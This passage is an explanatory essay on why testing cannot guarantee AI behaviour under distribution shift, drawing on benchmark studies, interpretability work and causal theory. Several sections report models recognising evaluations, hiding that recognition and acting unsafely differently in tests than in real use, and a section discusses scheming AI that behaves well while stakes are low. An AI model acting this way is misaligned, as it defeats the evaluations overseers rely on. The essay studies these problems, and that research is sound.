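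The real conversations came from public sources and may differ from a company's actual traffic. Li and colleagues also had to assume that the models answered honestly. The scores measure what models can do when asked, but not whether they would think of the question themselves or act on the answer.

Researchers therefore also count how often models mention, without prompting, that they are being tested. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found that 11 of 15 models did so in fewer than 5% of cases under every condition. But a low rate is hard to interpret, as shown by UK AI Security Institute results reported in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026). When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for its predecessor,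 Opus 4.5. Yet without prompting, it mentioned being tested only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%.

Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its written reasoning. The model, given an instruction restating its identity, marked 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but only 5.0% of requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. It also marked 14.8% of real conversations. Methods that read the model's internal activations did not reliably predict the symbol. The researchers trained this behaviour deliberately, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary models, but they show how much recognition can vary between tests.

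### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activations so that it talked less about being tested. In some cases the model then became more likely to take harmful actions. But according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and others found that models' statements about being tested had little effect on what they did. The same paper cites evidence that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities.

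*SayDo* (2026) tested language models that control simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the dangerous tasks where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. If suspicion caused the whole difference, and the model suspected half of all tests but never real use, the tests would show an unsafe rate of 31.5%, while the rate in real use would be 39%. The difference could also come from the tasks, since those that look artificial may be easier to handle safely. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be correct, but still carried out the unsafe instruction.

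Uncertainty alone can make a test hard to use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside organisation declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. More realistic tests can help. Anthropic rewrote the scenarios in its testing tool Petri to make them more plausible and added a realism filter, and both changes lowered the rate of evaluation awareness across ten models. But the models may only be mentioning tests less, so the lower rate doesn't show how much more realistic the tests became.

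### Why a safety test can't fully match real use

*The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* (2026) argues that however realistic test scenarios become, they will still differ from deployment in how much harm the model can do. Testers who don't yet trust a model have to limit that harm. A useful deployment has to give the model some power to affect the world, and therefore to cause harm. A sufficiently capable model might use this difference to work out whether it is being tested or deployed.

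Testers create this distribution shift on purpose. A safe test distribution gives zero probability to situations in which the model could do serious damage, which are the ones a safety claim most needs to cover. Neither the 300-test calculation nor any finite amplification factor B gives a limit there.

The difference also makes evaluation awareness hard to measure. Researchers could compare how the model behaves in an environment that resembles a test and in one that resembles deployment, but both environments would have to be safe, so both would still be tests. Researchers can only find out how the model behaves in a real deployment by deploying it, and the test was supposed to help them decide whether to do that.

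In response to the argument, one reader suggested making the imitation test and deployment easier to tell apart than the real ones. If the model can't separate the easy pair, it shouldn't be able to separate the hard one. The same reader admitted that researchers would first need to know how hard the real pair is to separate, and that a difference they had overlooked could make the task trivial. Another reader proposed a series of tests ranging from obvious to realistic, to find the point at which the model stops recognising them as tests. This works only if the model doesn't hide what it recognises.

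The argument is about capable models that might be hiding harmful aims. Its proponents acknowledge that real systems have limited abilities and that "safe" and "dangerous" are matters of degree. A company can give a model a little power first and more later, which provides evidence from real use. But the company must still assume that good behaviour at low stakes will continue at high ones, and a model with harmful aims could behave well only while the stakes are low, as a dishonest fund manager repays small investments to attract larger ones.

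### Using people to estimate what a model could notice

A follow-up, *Bounding eval awareness of human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift*, proposes testing whether a team of trusted human experts with AI tools can tell the environments apart. The team would work in two settings, one modelled on the tests and one with real access to computing systems and the internet. If they can't tell which is which, that is some evidence that a model of roughly expert ability couldn't either.

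Language models can infer a lot from small details of a text, so under the plan researchers would also train the model itself to classify records of the team's work as test or deployment. This step would be safe because the model would take no actions during it.

The proposal assumes that the team is at least as good as the model at finding and using evidence, and that its settings resemble the model's real ones closely enough. The proposers see a gap in the first assumption. The model gets only records of what people chose to explore, whereas in deployment it could use its own subtle inferences to decide where to look. They also expect the experiments to be expensive, and they don't expect the method to work for AI far beyond human ability.

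One reader objected that a model may be used a billion times and needs only one unmistakably real situation to fail. A much smaller number of tests can't show how convincing the most convincing of those situations will be. Under the 3/n rule, 300,000 tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of one in 100,000, which would mean 10,000 failures in a billion uses.

The proposers agree that their method can't rule out hidden harmful aims. It assumes that the model is a consistent agent that waits to act on such aims until it believes it is in real use. If a language model is more like a simulator of characters, it might produce a harmful one during deployment with no earlier sign. They write that if the model is only a function fitted to data, ruling out such behaviour means guaranteeing perfect generalisation across a distribution shift.

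### What a failure shows

Failing a robustness test is clearer evidence than passing one because a robustness claim covers every shift in a class. One counterexample refutes the claim, while a pass confirms it only for the shifts tested. If the claim allows a certain failure rate, refuting it takes enough failures to show that the actual rate is higher.

Tests for dangerous abilities have a similar asymmetry, although in these tests success is the worrying result. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains that completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails may only need better support. In one cybersecurity test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of software flaws of a certain type. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them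 with several attempts.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that honeypots, which are tests that offer a model an apparent chance to do harm unobserved, can reveal misalignment but never provide robust evidence of alignment. By Bayes' rule, a pass is still some evidence of alignment if a misaligned model would probably have failed. But testers have to justify that assumption on grounds other than the pass itself.

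Finding a harmful answer can be weaker evidence about a model's harm rate than finding none. In Kaur's comparison of harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, one harmful answer in 520 prompts supports the lower rate, because testers would expect about five at the higher rate. Finding none would support the lower rate more strongly. But with 520 prompts, one harmful answer carries more information than none when the higher rate is below about 0.13%.

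A failure can also have more than one explanation. The test may contain a wrong answer key, or a model may behave badly because it has detected that the scenario is simulated and nothing in it is real. Even when a failure is genuine, the test may not show what the model learned instead. When the CoinRun agent ignored the coin, it clearly hadn't learned to seek coins wherever they were, but that result alone couldn't show whether it had learned to reach the wall or to keep moving right.

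## What benchmarks of many shifts have found

Researchers have compared thousands of models across many kinds of distribution shift. These comparisons are more informative than a single test, and they provide the best evidence that learned systems often do generalise.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to modern neural networks. They tested each model on held-out examples from its training distribution and on a shifted test set, then plotted the two accuracies against each other, with one point per model.

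They rescaled both axes with the probit function, which converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On this scale, the points for many shifts fell almost exactly on a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy on the shifted data that the line accounts for. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photos in ten classes.

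| Training data | Shifted test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New photos, collected in nearly the same way | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photos from a different source | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same test photos with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 |
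| CIFAR-10 | The same test photos with random noise | 0.44 |

Models usually lost accuracy after the shift, but the loss was predictable where accuracies before and after the shift fell close to a line. Changing a model's size, training time or number of training examples moved it along the line but not off it. The distance bound in domain adaptation only limits the size of the loss, so this pattern is much more precise than the theory would suggest.

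The slope and offset of the line differ between shifts:

probit(shifted accuracy) = slope × probit(ordinary accuracy) + offset

Suppose a model has an ordinary accuracy of 95% and the slope is 1. Its shifted accuracy is 87% if the offset is −0.5, but 36% if the offset is −2, and models can fit the line perfectly in either case. A developer who expects a line for a new shift therefore knows which model to choose, but not whether it will be accurate enough.

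Finding the slope and offset normally takes labelled examples from the new source. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a method that doesn't need them. When accuracies fall on a line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree tend to fall on nearly the same line, and measuring agreement needs no labels. But the method fails if the labels for cats and dogs are swapped, because the networks agree as often as before while their accuracy drops sharply.

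### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues found one clear exception when they trained models to find tumours in images of breast tissue, then tested them on tissue from a new hospital that used different staining and imaging. Among models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove the spread.

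Random noise was another exception. When the researchers gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the photos, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

They explain both the line and this exception with a simple model. Each of two classes is a round cloud of points in a high-dimensional space. The shift rescales the clouds and pushes their centres in a random direction. In such a space, a random direction is almost at right angles to the one direction a linear classifier uses, so the push hardly affects its accuracy. The rescaling affects all classifiers in the same way, which puts them on a line.

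The drop in accuracy depends heavily on whether the push is in a random direction. Suppose a classifier has 95% ordinary accuracy, and the rescaling alone would reduce that to 87.5%. With 100,000 dimensions, a random push of three standard deviations typically changes the 87.5% by about 0.2 percentage points. A push of the same size aimed directly against the classifier reduces its accuracy to 3%.

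The theorem therefore assumes that the shift does not depend on the model. Miller and colleagues point out that an adversary who knows the models can break the linear trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. The assumption probably holds better for a shift caused by a new scanner than for one caused by a spammer trying to evade a filter.

### Methods designed for shift

If ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy so well, special methods for handling shift may add little. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested this with DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets that each contain several environments. The study trained models on all but one of a dataset's environments and tested them on the one left out. It compared plain training on the pooled data, known as empirical risk minimisation, with eight methods designed for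 shift, including invariant risk minimisation. The full comparison involved training 45,900 neural networks.

Plain training had an average accuracy of 67.0%, and the averages for the other eight methods ranged from 65.5% to 67.2%. Plain training also beat the best published results on four of the datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that it did so because they used a larger network, careful tuning and altered copies of the training images, and they say rival methods might improve with the same treatment.

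The comparison also depends on how developers choose a method's settings, such as its learning rate. On ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour is a spurious feature, the results were:

| How the researchers chose the settings | Plain training | Invariant risk minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Held-out data from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

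Invariant risk minimisation had a large advantage only when the researchers used labelled data from the test environment, which a developer facing an unknown shift doesn't have. Choosing settings on the training environments instead assumes that the test environment resembles them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that every method, including plain training, relies on an untestable assumption, and that developers can find out only later whether they chose well.

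Methods that perform equally can all perform poorly. Plain training reached only 47.2% accuracy on DomainBed's wildlife photos from unseen locations. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), large gaps remain on WILDS, a benchmark of ten real-world datasets, even for methods that excel on artificial tasks. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) notes that DomainBed's protocol doesn't deal with pretrained weights. Most of DomainBed's networks started from such weights, so pretraining may already have exposed them to something like the "new" environments.

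### Why plain training is hard to beat

Wang and colleagues blamed a shortage of training environments for these results. Other theoretical work from 2026 offers different explanations. *Generalization Bounds for Out-of-distribution Generalization* proves that, under some conditions, minimising the average error over the training environments is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible error rate, even if the learner doesn't know how far the test environment is from the training ones. On this account, the special methods do no better because there is almost no room for improvement. The same results also imply a no-free-lunch theorem, so the guarantee depends on those conditions.

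*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) attributes the pattern to the kind of shift. Special methods have a good chance of helping when the spurious feature is simple and its link to the label changes a lot between environments, as with colour in ColoredMNIST. DomainBed's other shifts are often subtle and spread over many features, so the spurious part is hard to isolate. Even on coloured digits, the advantage can shrink with more training data. In one version of the task, invariant risk minimisation beat plain training by 3 percentage points with 500 training examples and by 1 point with 2,000.

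Gains can be much larger when a method gets information about the new source. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) presents a method that uses a small number of unlabelled test inputs. The method improved on plain training by 38.9% on Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird, and by 49.5% on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. Most of the other methods tested did poorly, and some did worse than plain training.

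In *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, Zheng (2026) derives a bound that connects ordinary and shifted performance, and presents it as consistent with the findings of Miller and colleagues. One part of the bound shrinks as the learner gets more environments and more examples. The other part is proportional to the average distance between the training and test distributions, and Zheng concedes that it can't be reduced without access to the test data. If the two distributions share no inputs, as with red and yellow pixels, this part alone exceeds 200%, which makes the bound uninformative.

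### The dispute over counting arguments

The benchmark record also matters in a dispute about risk from advanced AI. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, has examined the possibility of "scheming", in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. One argument for expecting scheming is that far more goals would lead an AI to scheme than to behave well for the right reasons, so training should produce a schemer, other things equal. The post *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form of this argument, which is that if there are many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

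Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply to counting arguments with a parody. Far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than fit both, so by the same reasoning neural networks should almost always fail on new data. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Nearly every function that fits those 992 answers is wrong on most of the other problems, but trained networks do generalise.

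Training can also find bad solutions. In an experiment that Belrose and Pope describe, Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fit the training data and fail elsewhere. These networks scored below 53% on held-out data, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training, with the same possible weights available, reached 98.5%. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting the possible solutions doesn't help predict which ones training produces, and they cite Miller and colleagues as evidence that networks generalise even to data that look fairly different from the training data.

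Their objection to equal weighting is sound and matches the criticisms of Wolpert's average. But it doesn't weaken the argument that data alone can't provide guarantees, because that argument never relied on equal weighting.

The evidence Belrose and Pope cite also supports less than they conclude from it. The addition and Goldstein experiments tested networks on more cases of the kind they had trained on. Belrose and Pope describe Miller and colleagues as showing that training performance predicts test performance, but the study used accuracy on held-out data, not training data, and found exceptions. A scheming AI would also do well on all these benchmarks, so the results don't help distinguish it from an AI with good aims.

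Belrose and Pope also argue that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle cue. This argument is more relevant to scheming than the benchmark results because it concerns a specific, testable inductive bias.

The benchmark results still deserve weight, because a regularity that holds for thousands of models and several kinds of shift is inductive evidence of the kind science ordinarily relies on. A company that wants to use a satellite classifier on next year's images has good reason to expect the line to hold, because it held between earlier periods. Miller and colleagues similarly consider it reasonable to expect a line for shifts like those that have shown one.

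How far the evidence extends depends on how the tested shifts relate to future ones. The main results cover ten pairs of training and test sets, six of which start from CIFAR-10. If all ten were independent random draws from the shifts a developer will face, and all ten showed a line, the line could still fail for about a quarter of future shifts, by the same reasoning as for 300 tests without a failure.

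But researchers chose these shifts partly because the data were available. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* reports that the creators of NICO++, a later benchmark, measured the shifts in earlier datasets and found that they covered only a narrow range. Adding more shifts widens the sample, but each new deployment still requires generalising from tested shifts to an untested one.

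### Benchmarks that reward spurious features

A strong linear relationship between models' accuracy on the training distribution and their accuracy under shift may also indicate that a benchmark omits the most damaging shifts. Suppose an animal's shape identifies it correctly 75% of the time everywhere, while the background does so 90% of the time in training. Suppose also that models differ in the share of photos they classify by background, and that they classify the rest by shape.

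| Share judged by background | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy if background is right 80% of the time | Accuracy if background is right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 50% | 82.5% | 77.5% | 42.5% |
| 100% | 90% | 80% | 10% |

In the milder shift, the background becomes less reliable but is still a better guide than shape. Models that use it more are more accurate both before and after the shift, so the line slopes upwards. In the harsher shift, the line slopes downwards for the same models. A developer whose benchmark included only the milder shift would choose the model that is least accurate in the harsher one.

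In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Salaudeen and three co-authors argue that many popular benchmarks used to test whether models avoid spurious features contain shifts that don't make those features harmful. They think this explains both why models with higher accuracy on the original data also do better on the shifted data and why plain training succeeds. In earlier theoretical work, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen and others showed that a reliable test has to reverse the link between the spurious feature and the label, or weaken it enough. They also showed that benchmarks with such a reversal lack a strong positive correlation between the two accuracies.

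This criticism concerns what the benchmarks measure and doesn't cast doubt on the observed lines. If most shifts in practice are mild, the benchmarks may represent practice quite well, but whether they do has to be tested for each use.

An average can also hide a reversal within a single test set. In the milder shift above, the background might be right for 70% of photos in one group, which makes up 60% of the test set, and for 95% in the other. The overall figure is still 80%, so relying on the background still looks helpful. But in the first group, a model that uses only the background scores 70%, while a model that uses only shape scores 75%.

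In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a search method called OODSelect to find subsets of widely used benchmarks where models with higher ordinary accuracy had lower accuracy under the shift. Some of these subsets contained more than half of the test examples.

A search of this kind could also pick out mislabelled photos, which better models would get "wrong" more often. To avoid the related problem of confusing spurious features with plain difficulty, the researchers separated out the examples that models most often got wrong, according to MIT IMES's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*. They also report that the subsets are coherent in meaning, which random errors would not be.

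Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong training labels, combined with many irrelevant features, can also make ordinary and shifted accuracy negatively correlated. A model can fit the wrong labels by giving weight to irrelevant features, which may barely reduce its accuracy until those features shift.

The choice of benchmark also matters for language tasks. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found that shifted datasets for question answering differed greatly in how well they revealed existing models' reliance on known shortcuts. Large models that handle both images and text also rely on shortcuts. The best model tested in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) scored 37.9% on questions that target these shortcuts, so the score is not an estimate of accuracy in everyday use.

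### What large training sets change

Large models trained on web data often do well on inputs that earlier models handled poorly. One explanation is that their training data already contain similar inputs, so the shift is smaller.

*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) illustrates this on a small scale with coloured digits. Models trained on environments where colour usually matched the label failed when the link reversed. Adding another environment with the usual link didn't help much, but adding one with the reversed link brought the worst result much closer to the typical one, because the new data covered the relevant change.

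Miller and colleagues saw something similar with pretraining on ImageNet, which moved models to a different line for wildlife camera photos but not for satellite images. They conjecture that training on ImageNet's photos, which are taken from many angles, makes a network more robust to new camera positions, and that this doesn't help with satellite images because they are all taken from directly overhead.

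*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation on CLIP, a type of model that learns from images and their captions. CLIP models had done well on drawings and other stylised pictures, which researchers had treated as out of distribution even though web data include many of them. CLIP models trained on web images without stylised pictures did substantially worse on them, so training examples of the same style accounted for much of the earlier success.

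The experiments with Olmo 3 and copied benchmark questions suggested the same for language models. But training data can cover a problem without containing all of it. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) studies models that write out intermediate steps. A model that has learned to translate English into French and French into German can translate English into German in two steps, even if it has never seen that pair.

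Their main theorem limits the error on the whole problem to the sum of the errors on its steps, times a factor that doesn't depend on the number of steps. In a simple case, if each of ten steps goes wrong 1% of the time, at most 10% of the final answers are wrong. In experiments with symbolic puzzles and school mathematics, models that wrote out their steps also handled combinations they hadn't seen in training.

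This is real generalisation to new problems, and it may explain part of why language models are so useful. It also rests on an explicit assumption in the theorem, that the individual steps resemble those in the training data. If they don't, the bound gains a term for each step, equal to the largest change in error that the shift could cause for any model in the class. Like Δ in the distance bound, that term depends on data from the new distribution.

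In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen describes a trend of researchers assuming that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accurate performance in deployment. Broad data make many familiar shifts harmless, which is a great practical success. But a guarantee would also require a reason to think that the data cover future inputs or the steps needed to handle them.

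## What knowing the mechanism adds

Broad training data give one reason to expect good behaviour on new inputs, and knowledge of a model's mechanism can give another. Suppose a developer reads the weights of the cat and dog network and finds that nothing it computes depends on the top-left pixel. The network must then treat a yellow pixel there the same as a red one, even though nobody has tested it on a yellow pixel. This follows from the weights, however many photos the developer tried. The sparsity theorem requires the same kind of knowledge.

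Nobody can yet read the weights of a large network in this way. Researchers have come closest with very small networks that do arithmetic.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. The inputs are two whole numbers from 0 to 112, and the answer is the remainder after dividing their sum by 113, so 60 + 60 gives 7. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

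The network soon memorised its training pairs, but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Training accuracy was perfect before and after this change, so it could not show which kind of solution the network had.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out the final algorithm from the weights. Picture the 113 numbers evenly spaced around a circle, like the hours on a clock. Adding modulo 113 is the same as adding angles, because a full turn leads back to the start. The network uses five such circles, which arrange the numbers in different orders. On each circle the number a has the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113 and k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. The algorithm has four steps:

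1. Convert a and b into the sines and cosines of their angles.
2. Combine these into the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b, using standard formulas such as cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb).
3. For each candidate answer c, calculate cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 when c is correct.
4. Add up the results from the five circles and choose the candidate with the highest total.

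With a single circle, a wrong answer can score almost as high as the correct one. For k = 14, a candidate that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. If all five circles have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6. This gap depends only on how far off the candidate is, so it is the same for every pair, tested or not. Someone who had confirmed the four steps could therefore predict all 12,769 answers without running the network.

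Several checks supported this account. A sum of five cosine waves explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs clearly worsened the network's performance, while keeping only those five reduced its loss by 70%.

Knowing the algorithm also lets us predict a failure that tests on small numbers would not reveal. If someone used this network for ordinary addition, its answers would be right for sums up to 112 and 113 too low for larger ones.

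Looking inside the network also revealed a change that didn't show up in testing. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the loss on training and test pairs hardly moved, but the network's success on its training pairs came to depend more and more on the five frequencies. The general algorithm was forming well before test accuracy rose. Nanda and colleagues could measure this only because they already knew the frequencies from the finished network, and they could not predict when the rise would come.

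Ordinary testing would have been enough here, since the researchers could check every pair. Knowing the mechanism is more valuable when nobody can list all the inputs, but the mechanism is also harder to find then. Nanda and colleagues note that their analysis took a lot of manual work, and that larger models use more circuits to do harder tasks.

### Two algorithms with the same accuracy

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. They call the algorithm above the Clock. They found a different algorithm, the Pizza, in a network whose attention layer they had held fixed, which made it hard for the network to multiply information from the two inputs.

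The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle, which lies inside it, and works out which "slice" the midpoint is in. This goes wrong when the numbers are opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The scores for a candidate c on one circle are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

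The extra factor shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite points on a circle. Networks compensate by using several circles, because numbers opposite on one circle can be close together on another. Zhong and colleagues examined a network of each kind, both with perfect accuracy, and then removed all but three circles from each.

| | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer's score on one circle | 1 for every pair | from 0 to 1, depending on a − b |
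| Pairs most at risk | none in particular | pairs nearly opposite on the circle |
| Accuracy with all circles | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy with three circles | 100% | 91.4% |

For the Pizza network's three main circles (k = 17, 3 and 44), the formula gives the correct answer a total of 3 when the inputs are equal, but only about 0.9 when they differ by 26. The correct answer still has the highest total, but a smaller disturbance could put another answer above it. With only one circle left, the network's accuracy was 32.8%, and it fell to zero for certain differences between the inputs.

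The two networks therefore give the same answers on every possible input, but knowing their algorithms leads to different predictions about what happens if someone damages or compresses them. Which algorithm a network learned depended on details such as its width and the strength of its attention. Many networks used neither. Only 34.3% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, as did about 6% to 12% of the deeper ones. Finding the algorithm in one network is therefore weak evidence about another, even if both learned the same task from the same data.

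Later work disputes earlier descriptions of what these networks do. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one strategy. On their account, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the network picks the candidate that belongs to every group. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied whole groups of neurons in the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained. They found that the supposed Clock network had the same disc-shaped internal pattern as the Pizza network, and that its neurons also responded most strongly when a and b were close. They conclude that the Clock, as earlier work described it, "does not occur naturally in practice".

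The damage experiments measured how the two networks reacted, so any new account still has to explain why they reacted differently. But if Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, an explanation that had passed several careful checks was wrong about the intermediate steps of a one-layer network.

Researchers can also miss a simple mechanism. Networks that multiply modulo a prime had seemed to use a much messier algorithm than networks that add. *The Discrete-Log Clock*, a 2026 workshop paper, attributes the apparent messiness to the wrong mathematical tool. With a tool suited to multiplication, it finds that the network uses logarithms to turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so adding the exponents gives their product, 3⁵, which is 5.

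### Rats, people and the extrapolator's circle

A network's algorithm determines its output, but whether that output is right also depends on the world. Scientists have long faced a similar problem with animal experiments. A chemical's effects in rats carry over to people if the chemical works through the same mechanism in both. But to know that the mechanism is the same, toxicologists seem to need to know already how the chemical works in people, which would make the rat experiment unnecessary. The philosopher Daniel Steel called this the extrapolator's circle in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*.

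Steel's solution is to compare only part of the mechanism. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the animal, then identify the stages where animals and people are likely to differ and compare those. If every route to the outcome passes through one late stage, checking that stage can replace checks on the earlier ones.

He illustrates this with aflatoxin, a poison from mould on nuts and grain. It causes liver cancer in rats at doses that do little to mice. In both species, liver enzymes turn it into a compound that damages DNA, but mice then neutralise the compound much faster. Human liver tissue resembles rat liver tissue at this step, so rats are the better guide. Toxicologists could learn this from tissue samples without exposing anyone to the poison.

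This method avoids the circle because it needs only partial knowledge of the target. It still assumes that researchers know where differences are likely, so a difference that nobody suspected, like the red pixel, would go unchecked.

A trained network is an easier case than a rat in one respect, because the copy in Indiana has the same weights as the copy in New York and therefore the same mechanism. But developers still have to ask whether their account of that mechanism holds on the new inputs, which may activate parts of the network that hardly mattered before. They also have to ask whether the right answers still depend on the same features. If developers had proved that the pneumonia network looked only at the lungs, they still would not have learned that Mount Sinai labelled films by a looser standard.

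Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a mathematical treatment of that last question, known as transportability. They draw a process as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and mark the variables whose causes differ between the two populations. The diagram then determines whether a result from one population carries over to the other, and how to adjust it.

In a trial in one city, a drug might raise the recovery rate by 10 percentage points among good readers and by 30 points among poor readers. Half the people there are poor readers, so the average effect is 20 points. In a second city, 80% are poor readers. Suppose that reading ability has no influence on the drug's effect, that the drug works better in older people, and that the poor readers in the first city are the older people.

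If the second city has more poor readers because its population is older in the same proportion, the effect there is

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 26 points

If the cities have the same mix of ages and the second one has worse schools, the effect is still 20 points. The trial results and the reading scores are the same in both cases, so a researcher has to know why the scores differ to decide whether to adjust.

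Pearl and Bareinboim's procedure is complete, which means that when it finds no valid adjustment, no other method can find one from the same diagram and data. But the researcher has to supply the diagram, and a wrong diagram can lead to a wrong adjustment.

### What robust behaviour reveals about an agent

Transportability theory shows how causal knowledge can support robustness. Conversely, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent robust to a large enough class of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

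Their agent observes some features of its environment and makes a decision. Its reward depends on that decision and on the state of the environment. The agent's regret is how far its average reward falls short of the best possible. The theorem concerns local interventions, which change one variable by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the others. Examples are forcing a variable to a certain value, moving an object by a fixed distance, and swapping yes and no. Random mixtures of these changes also count as local interventions. The agent knows which shift has occurred.

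If the agent makes the best decision under every shift in this class, its decisions determine the causal diagram and the probabilities of all the variables that affect the reward. If its regret is small but not zero, they determine an approximate model whose errors grow in proportion to the regret. There are rare exceptions. A variable that affects how spread out the rewards are, but never their average, can't be inferred from the agent's decisions.

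The proof looks for the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent bets on whether a patient has pneumonia, without seeing the patient, and wins one point if it is right. An unknown share q of patients have the disease. An intervention gives pneumonia to a random share p of patients and leaves the rest alone, so the share with pneumonia becomes

p + (1 − p)·q

The best bet changes from "no" to "yes" when this share passes one half. If all the patients are non-smokers and the agent switches at p = 2/7, q is 30%. If an intervention makes them all smokers and the agent switches at p = 1/6, q is 40%. An observer who sees only the bets can work out that smoking raises the risk of pneumonia by 10 percentage points.

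Richens and Everitt used this approach to recover causal models from simulated agents in 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden variables. The recovered models became less accurate as the agents' regret increased.

An agent's behaviour can reveal a lot about what it has learned, but Richens and Everitt's theorem doesn't identify the computation inside the agent. A table listing the best decision for every shift would satisfy the theorem just as well as an agent that reasons about causes. Richens and Everitt claim only that the agent's policy contains the same information as a causal model.

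The theorem also assumes robustness. To apply it, a developer has to know that the agent does well under local interventions on every variable that affects the reward, including variables the agent can't observe. Success on a limited set of tests doesn't establish this, as the CoinRun agent showed. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to a smaller class of shifts would reveal a less complete causal model.

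Their class of shifts also leaves out some realistic ones, such as changes in how cases are selected for the data or the appearance of new variables. The proof covers only tasks where the agent's decision doesn't alter the part of the environment that determines its reward. Classifying X-rays is such a task, but playing CoinRun is not, though Richens and Everitt think they could extend the proof.

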